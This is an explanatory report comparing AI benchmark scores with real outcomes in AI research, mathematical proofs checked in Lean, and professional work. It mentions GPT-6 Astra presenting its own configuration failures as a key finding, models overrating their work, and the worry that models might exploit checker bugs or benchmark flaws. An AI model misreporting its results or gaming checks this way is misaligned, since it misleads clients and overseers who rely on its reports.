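According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, AI completed 91.3 percent of DeepMind's code changes as of September, but only 11.9 percent of merge requests went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, researchers had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts. Training a large model also takes months, no matter how quickly the code is written.

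The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term means that AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim self-improvement runs without people.

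Both accounts could be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI could be doing much of that work while progress continues at its old pace, and without AI it would have slowed. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so DeepMind may also have sped up since October. The October account has stronger support because it rests on an index the laboratory tracked over time. A faster release schedule is harder to interpret, because the four models balance speed and depth differently and a company can turn one advance into several products.

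## AI mathematics tests and proved theorems

OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. In September 2026 the company's GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent. Over roughly the same period, AI systems went from slightly improving known results to settling conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

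The headline metric is the FrontierMath score. The user is a mathematician or computer scientist who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, and the outcome measure is which open problems AI helps settle. Many mathematicians care just as much about why a theorem holds, and the new proofs have been less useful for that.

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test made up of new problems written by mathematicians, in November 2024. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a very large number, that is hard to guess but that a program can check. The leading models of the time solved under 2 percent. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of 48 harder problems, on which AI systems scored near zero for a while. According to MindStudio, a software company, one mathematics professor could barely solve some of the Tier 4 problems and hoped AI systems would score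 zero.

Models are allowed to search the web and run code during the test. The problems aren't public, so these tools don't give away the answers, but they can help a model find a shortcut. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

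OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the withheld 20, although with so few problems the difference could be chance. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the withheld 20.

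Astra's score of 98 percent (97.6 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) comes from a second version of Tier 4, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures. On that version, OpenAI's previous model scored 83 percent and three Claude models scored between 73 and 88. Most of these scores match fractions of 41, so the test probably has 41 problems, of which Astra missed one. A later model could score only slightly higher, even if it were much better at mathematics.

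### Three results from late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are too large to solve exactly. One example is splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best split of a large network, but a method from the 1990s always gets at least about 88 percent as many links as the best one. The conjecture implies that for this and many similar problems, even a slightly better guarantee is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. Computer scientists had spent two decades deriving results that assumed the conjecture, and the proof turned all of them into theorems.

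OpenAI's model produced the proof, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. In one equivalent form, for every x above 2,657 the error is less than

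√x × ln x / 8π.

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula allows an error of about 1.1 million.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in an easier setting, then steered the work towards one where two ideas could perhaps be combined. Alpöge credited Claude with an essential suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in the language.

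Two weeks later an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that there are no "exotic" spheres in four dimensions, by constructing some. An ordinary sphere is the two-dimensional surface of a ball, and a four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface of a ball in five dimensions. The points of an exotic sphere can be matched with those of the ordinary sphere of the same dimension without tearing, but every such matching has something like a crease in it, so calculus on one sphere doesn't carry over to the other. Mathematicians had known since the 1950s that exotic spheres exist in seven dimensions.

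OpenAI published two routes to this result. One uses monopoles, a tool that came to geometry from physics, and has a Lean proof. The other relies on "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues while working as a research mathematician. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted but noted that nobody had yet checked the lasagna route in Lean. Morrison set up a public project to do so and invited readers to contribute using their own AI systems. The papers also show that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres, while the Lean theorem establishes one counterexample, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

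### What a proof checker rules out

Mathematicians want proofs, and a proof checker tests proofs, so the test nearly matches the goal. FrontierMath is one step further from the goal because it checks only final answers, which is how the 2011 preprint could help. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a small program called the kernel, which rejects the whole proof if a single step fails.

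In the model M = G + ξ, where a metric M is the real goal G plus some error ξ, a sound proof checker keeps the error close to zero. However hard a company trains its models to satisfy the checker, any proof the checker accepts is still valid. Software tests are weaker because they try a program on only some inputs, while a proof covers every case.

The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Stated in Lean for all "natural numbers", the theorem is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, although no proof of it would pass. The opposite mistake can turn a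 hard conjecture into an easy one, and then a valid proof establishes very little.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already written and vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Other statements are much harder to vet. An AI company announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, but that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

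The number of papers with Lean code would be a poor metric. About 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release came with such code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while the code proves only a corollary. Papers without any Lean code have even less protection against mistakes, and three of them turned out to have a sign error.

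A bug in the kernel could also let a false proof through. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had seen no AI do this unless asked (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to the standard axioms of set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of several checkers that accepted Alpöge's code. Another took 28 minutes to check the entire proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

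No person could read it that fast, or perhaps at all. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is complete for someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but most of the work of understanding why remains, and human reading is now the bottleneck.

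That bottleneck may not last. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a complaint that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts, and a report that someone had got a clearer version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for one.

### Whether the scores foretold the theorems

The table sets the best Tier 4 scores discussed above beside what AI systems were doing with open problems at about the same time.

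| Period | Tier 4 score | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | Small improvements on 23 of 67 problems |
| First half of 2026 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | Unit-distance conjecture disproved |
| July–August 2026 | 88% (Claude Fable 5, second version) | Jacobian conjecture disproved; a theorem on quantum games proved |
| September 2026 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, second version) | Navier–Stokes equations shown to break down |
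| October–December 2026 | Almost no room to rise | Unique Games, Riemann, exotic four-spheres |

The first row describes a test of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. It matched the best known result on 36 other problems and fell short on eight. One of the mathematicians involved told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of the improvements with a few months' work.

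By May 2026 this had changed. OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that was exciting in itself and not just as a sign of things to come.

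Scores and results rose together, but showing that one predicted the other is harder. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, a public model with a published score. In July, Alpöge used it to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be undone by another polynomial formula. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified the result. Many of the other results came from unreleased models with no published Tier 4 score, so nobody outside the companies can compare those models' scores with their results.

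Attempts on the open problems gave mixed signals. In August an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a particular function. But it raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 to at least 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In hindsight this looks like a better early sign than any benchmark score. A failed attempt could also mislead. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that players who share quantum entanglement become less likely to win every copy of a game at once as the number of copies grows, and he hoped to show that their chances fall exponentially. Yuen recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he saw little progress when he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, but about a month later OpenAI had a proof.

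Forecasters underestimated the scores too. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4 percent chance that any system would reach 90 percent by the end of the year.

FrontierMath therefore indicated the direction of progress fairly well but its timing poorly. From September, its scores could no longer distinguish a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis from one that was only excellent at hard exercises. Like SWE-bench Verified, it had nearly reached its ceiling, while mathematical results kept improving. A better forecast would need a fixed list of open problems and a record of every attempt, including failures. The AlphaEvolve team published such a record, but companies mostly announce successes, so a success rate can't be calculated.

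The theorems also depended on human preparation that benchmark scores don't measure. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow under smooth forces can break down. OpenAI's model proved in September that it can, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Quanta Magazine traces some of the groundwork to Hou and Luo, who in 2013 simulated a fluid in a cylinder that seemed to break down under simpler equations. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version of the result.

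### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks mathematics is a preview of AI research. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI systems are automating proof but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thinks AI research needs them even less, because an AI laboratory, unlike a mathematician, mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

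Patel also argues that much progress in AI comes from combining existing ideas. The researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because the main ideas behind it were already known. A system that keeps trying combinations might find the next design like it much sooner.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, differs from them more in his forecasts than in his view of present-day work. He agrees that current models'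 limited ability to learn makes them less productive, and calls it naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work.

Their dispute depends largely on how easily AI research can be checked. Parts of it resemble mathematics, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. But no checker can certify in half an hour that a new training method will produce a better large model. Researchers usually try the method on small models first, and it may fail on large ones, where a full test can take months. They also have to decide what "better" means, often with benchmarks that can leak or contain broken tasks. An AI system searching for better training methods could end up exploiting those flaws, which a proof checker would prevent in mathematics.

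Patel's best evidence comes from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. That supports Patel's claim that AI is already speeding up AI research, but Kapoor and colleagues would also expect AI to do well on well-scoped tasks.

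## AI test scores and professional work

In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data and benchmarks to AI developers, reported that leading AI models scored close to 100 percent on accounting tasks on which licensed accountants averaged about 37 percent. A month later Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, reported that six recent models had attempted its employees' work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee on any task.

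The headline metric is a model's score on one benchmark or several combined, as in Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single number. The user is an employer or client who pays for office work such as a chart, a set of accounts or an advertisement, and the outcome measure is whether they would accept the result. For a whole economy, the outcome measure is again output per hour.

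### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents some tasks from his own job, and the agents failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). By October Epoch AI had turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the planning of experiments. Six models each got about as much background as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

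Epoch AI graded the models' work on the same points it would use to judge an employee's. A score of 100 percent means it would be fine to hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent in the November round. When two Claude models analysed a data centre, their work met the standard expected of a contractor but not the standard for employees. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

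The 17-point difference is surprising because the two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. The table shows both measures, using October index scores from Mantell and Stewart and the November record from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Share of rubric met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
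| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | close to Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Anthropic's model improved on both measures. OpenAI's gained several points on the index but did not improve on the work tasks. This looks like a small stall, though the rounds were only about a month apart, and each of the 11 equally weighted tasks accounts for about 9 points of the average. Two or three bad results, or a change in the tasks or the grading, could produce a 17-point difference.

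An index can also hide what a model is good at. Lee broke the score down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, soon after GPT-6 Astra took the lead. The model had set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Other tests of professional work also rank the newest models differently from Epoch AI's tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. An employer choosing between the two models would learn little from the index and should probably try both on its own work.

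### Why 65 percent can be a failed task

Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work had it come from an employee. Such work can still earn marks, partly because the easy items on a rubric count as much as the hard ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that could earn marks for its code and layout and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

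A second reason is that a model is less likely to get a whole job right than any one part of it. If a client needs ten things to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each item right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

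Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true chances at the top of the table are probably higher, but the pattern should still hold. A rubric score can rise a long way while acceptable work remains rare, and the last few points can then make a large difference to the client.

A flawed draft may also save time. If a job takes a person h hours, checking the AI's version takes c hours, and a share f of the versions are so bad that the person has to start again, the average time with AI is

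c + f × h.

AI saves time when its failure rate, f, is below 1 − c/h, where h is the hours a person needs to do the job and c is the hours needed to check the AI's work. For a five-hour job that takes one hour to check, AI saves time even if it fails nearly four times in five. If checking takes four hours, it has to succeed more than four times in five. Whether a draft that scores 65 percent helps depends heavily on how easily someone can find its errors, which is harder when the model reports them as discoveries.

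Epoch AI's standard is demanding, since employees can ask questions and revise a first draft. The test also leaves out work that AI already does well. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work. If the task had stayed in and scored 100 percent, the October average would have risen only from 65 to about 68 percent, but models would have met the standard on one task instead of none. As the group removes more solved tasks, it will keep getting low scores from a shrinking share of its work.

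### Twelve accountants

Mercor's study used month-end closes, in which an accountant goes through a company's files, finds the right figures and completes the books for the month. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 accountants to do four of these closes. Mercor calls the accountants junior, but all were certified public accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average. They worked without AI, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

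The accountants' scores ranged from zero to about 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts, each in ten minutes or less. It cost 21 cents per correct rubric item, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for people to improve on them. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

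The scoring makes these results poor evidence that AI is nearly three times as good at accounting. Mercor had simplified the tasks from a benchmark that included hard-to-spot requirements meant to make models fail. These requirements compounded, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers had expected about 30 percent from a junior accountant and 55 percent from a mid-level one, so the accountants' 37 percent was no surprise. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Real firms rely on both, and need far more than 37 percent of their accounting to be right to stay in business.

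The tasks also suited the models because they rewarded searching through files and following detailed instructions, and left out talking to clients and deciding which questions to ask. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that its benchmarks measure valuable work, but Barton acknowledges the tasks' limits and writes that the company considered withholding the results for fear that people would misread them.

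Other work with numbers is still much harder for AI. Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund and build benchmarks, lists MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra has the best result, 15.8 percent, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The same model gets 7.9 percent with ChatGPT's own tools. "Accounting and finance" is evidently too broad a category for a claim about what AI can do.

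### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark from 240 paid jobs that freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median completion time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

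When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Opus 4.6 later succeeded on ten. In July 2026, Fable 5 reached 38 projects, or 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With 240 projects, the plausible range is about 1 to 5 percent for the first result and 12 to 21 percent for the latest, so chance alone can't explain the rise.

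The first published score for Fable 5 was 16.1 percent, slightly higher than the later one. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the score would still be 14.6 percent if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects. The later score implies that it passed three of them.

The scoring rule stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, but the test conditions changed. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until the first one had improved it. So the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects better tools and more money as well as better models. The three newest models are easier to compare because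 only their budgets differed. GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 percent of projects and Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 percent, both with a smaller budget than Fable 5.

The cost of failed projects also matters to a client. If Fable 5 spent its whole $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Fable 5 would be cheaper only if it spent less than about $100 per project. The actual cost may well be below $950, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that most projects would finish without reaching it. But that cost doesn't include the time the client would spend finding out which projects had failed.

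The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, and the result is a good example of a metric losing its tie to usefulness. The team tuned the judge on older models until it passed about 3 percent of their work, as people had. It then judged two newer models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
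| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The rate rose roughly sixfold according to the judge, but only doubled or a little more according to people. The newer models produced work that looked finished on the surface. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which AI agents are still weak at doing. The judge ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it could still help someone who only wants to know which one is better.

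In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expected rising scores to go along with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. For example, the index leaves out any project that requires the freelancer to talk to the client. Most of its test projects are private, which protects them from leaking into training data but makes them hard for outsiders to inspect. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, rates it "Not enough info".

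### Agents' Last Exam

A second work benchmark, led by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a program instead of human judges to grade tasks that experts adapted from projects they had completed. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* reports that the best agent at launch passed 26 percent of the tasks. In the latest results on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 38.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra 34.2 percent.

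The leaderboard also gives an average score with partial credit, which is 63.2 percent for Opus 5.5. Comparing that with the 26 percent from launch would make progress look three times as large as it was, because the launch figure counts only tasks that an agent passed in full. If a passed task scores 100 percent, Opus 5.5 earned an average of about 40 percent on the tasks it failed.

Even the full pass rates are not strictly comparable, because the set of tasks has changed. Version 1.1 of the benchmark has 122 reference tasks, and the leaderboard describes 147 public ones. None of the leading pass rates equals a whole number of tasks out of either total, so they may be averages over several runs or come from another set. A rise of about 12 points in less than a year is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

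Snorkel AI's launch article gives an average pass rate of 2.6 percent on the hardest tier, while its *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a summary of a June talk, puts it below 1 percent. Models almost certainly didn't get worse. Adding weak agents would lower the average, which is a poor measure of how well the best agents perform.

Companies now have a reason to aim at this benchmark, since OpenAI included it in the results it published when launching GPT-6 Astra. Work that wouldn't please a client can also more easily get a good mark from a program than from a panel of people. Kan and colleagues also object to basing the tasks on a US government list of occupations, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. That objection is fair for someone tracking the most expensive models, but an official who wants to know how AI will affect ordinary office workers would prefer the broader list.

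### Scientists' saved hours

Surveys of workers show whether AI helps outside a test, as long as the respondents can judge this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half said they used it every day.

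Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week. If scientists spent all of it on equally productive work, their output would rise by about a fifth. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. For a similar reason, the number of software releases grew much less than the amount of code.

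A longer list of hypotheses can be useful if it lets scientists pick better ones to test, but the survey doesn't show whether it does. Nobody measured the hours independently, either. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own time savings, and Google sells the kind of tool the survey asked about. The answers about backlogs are perhaps more trustworthy than those about hours, because they run against what a seller of AI would want to hear.

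### Adoption, revenue and productivity statistics

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of going on general sale, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. Like companies' repeat purchases of computers, this suggests that AI is useful for something. The figures don't show what, because someone who asks for a recipe counts the same as someone who drafts a contract.

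Revenue is a somewhat stronger sign because customers have to pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026). Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so revenue may understate how much use has grown. However, companies often pay by the amount of text a model processes, and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Some customers are also experimenting, or buying because their competitors do.

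None of this has clearly shown up in productivity statistics. In October 2026, Barton judged that AI was adding little, if anything, to US productivity growth. Solow described much the same puzzle for computers.

A rough calculation suggests that the statistics couldn't yet show much either way. Stanford HAI estimates the U.S. consumer surplus from generative AI, the value people get beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. That is about 0.6 percent of the country's output of roughly $30 trillion. Spread over three years, it comes to about 0.2 percentage points a year, and official output figures don't count consumer surplus.

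Savings inside companies count towards measured productivity, but they also start small. Suppose AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 40 percent and those tasks make up 5 percent of all labour costs. The total saving is 2 percent. Spread over five years, that adds 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide an effect of that size, as with computers in 1990. A flat productivity figure in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't useful at work, though it does rule out very large effects so far.

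### Missing capability, unreliable capability and slow adoption

AI might do less for an employer than its test scores suggest because it can't do the work, because it succeeds only some of the time, or because nobody has put it to use yet. Distinguishing the first two explanations requires running the same task many times, since a single failure is consistent with both. If a model fails all 20 attempts, it probably lacks the ability, but if it succeeds 12 times, it has the ability and is too unreliable to do the task unsupervised. Epoch AI's single attempts and the Remote Labor Index mostly don't establish whether failures come from inability or unreliability.

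The best evidence of missing capability comes from research tasks. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a new training technique that would match the gains from a recent human-written paper the models had never seen. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15 percent of those gains. This was only one paper, and most human researchers would also fail to match it. But the result is consistent with Epoch AI's own research tasks, in which models had trouble designing informative experiments.

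The recent mathematical proofs show that AI can do some open-ended work, but an agent planning an experiment has no proof checker to reject its bad attempts. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely criticise it, which is why the Center's second agent helped. Part of the apparent lack of capability may therefore be poor checking, which would be easier to fix.

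A model's occasional failures matter more when jobs depend on one another. The analyst firm Signal65 found that the best model it had tested completed 98.6 percent of single jobs. In a chain of five such jobs, the chance that all succeed is 0.986⁵, or about 93 percent, and steps that require the model to look something up reduce it to about 90 percent. Even with single jobs, a company that runs 10,000 a month would get about 140 failures and would have to find them among the successes.

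Mercor's perfect scores suggest that models may be better than this at accounting, but after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, or higher because the attempts covered only four tasks. That rate would be far too high for an accounting firm that didn't check the results. Checking might take nearly as long as doing the work, because the reviewer has to search the same files for any number the model overlooked.

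Slow adoption can explain a gap between test scores and professional work only where models already do the work well enough, so the low scores on the Remote Labor Index are not evidence of slow adoption. Epoch AI began to automate its chart-making task soon after a model could do it, but it is an organisation of AI researchers with few clients to reassure, and most employers will take longer. Rapid growth in the number of people who use AI doesn't rule out slow adoption, since a firm can give everyone a chatbot without changing its procedures.

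Accounting is the most promising place to look for a delay caused by slow adoption. Barton expects substantial productivity gains there in the coming years even if models stopped improving today. This is easy to check because firms record the hours they spend on each client. If the hours for a month-end close fall as firms rearrange the work, slow adoption was the main obstacle. If firms use the tools widely for several years and the hours barely change, the tests probably left out the part of the job that takes the most time.

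## Warning signs from the earlier cases, applied to AI

Engineers warned about heat in processors two to four years before speed stopped keeping pace with transistor counts. In drug research, the first warnings came about thirty years after output per dollar began to fall. The table gives the dates for the five earlier cases, with a question mark beside uncertain dates.

| Technology and metric | Onset | Warning | Admission | Replacement | Main cause | Outcome measure |
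|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors: transistor count | 2003 | 1999 or 2001 | 2004 | None | Heat stopped clock speeds rising | SPEC integer scores |
| Compact cameras: megapixels | 2004? | 2004 | 2009 | By 2009, for enthusiasts only | Blur and noise with small pixels | Laboratory tests of detail and noise |
| Cars: official CO2 | Late 1990s? | 2011? | 2017 | 2017–2018 | Carmakers optimised for the test | Drivers' fuel records |
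| Medicines: laboratory throughput | 1950 or earlier? | 1980 or 2003 | None clear | None | Disputed: less predictive tests, cheap rivals, stricter rules | New drugs per dollar of research |
| Business computers: computing power | About 1973? | 1987 | None | None | Few computers, slow reorganisation | Output per hour |

Warnings came early when someone could calculate the problem from physics, as with leakage in processors and diffraction in compact cameras. They took a decade or more for cars, medicines and national productivity, where the problem appeared only in records of outcomes. In three cases, a clear admission followed the warning by roughly three to six years, but that is too few cases to establish a typical delay.

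All five cases are well known because a gap appeared between the metric and usefulness, so they are a poor sample. They can show how often a warning sign was present when there was a gap, but not how often it appears when there isn't one. Suppose a sign appears for 90 percent of metrics with a gap and 30 percent of those without, and that one metric in ten has a gap. Among 100 metrics, the sign would appear for 9 with a gap and 27 without, so three in four alarms would be false. Of the five cases, only computers before 1995 offer a check on false alarms, because anyone who concluded from the flat productivity figures that computers would never help businesses was soon wrong.

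### Six signs

| Sign | How to measure it | Where it appeared, and how early | Computers before 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome measure rises more slowly than the metric | Measure outcomes the same way on at least two dates | Cars: in fuel records from 2001, ten years before the warning. Medicines: from 1950. Processors: within a year or two | False alarm |
| The mechanism linking them has ended | Work out why the metric should help users, then measure the steps in between | Processors: two to four years before the split. Cameras: calculable before a model went on sale | No alarm |
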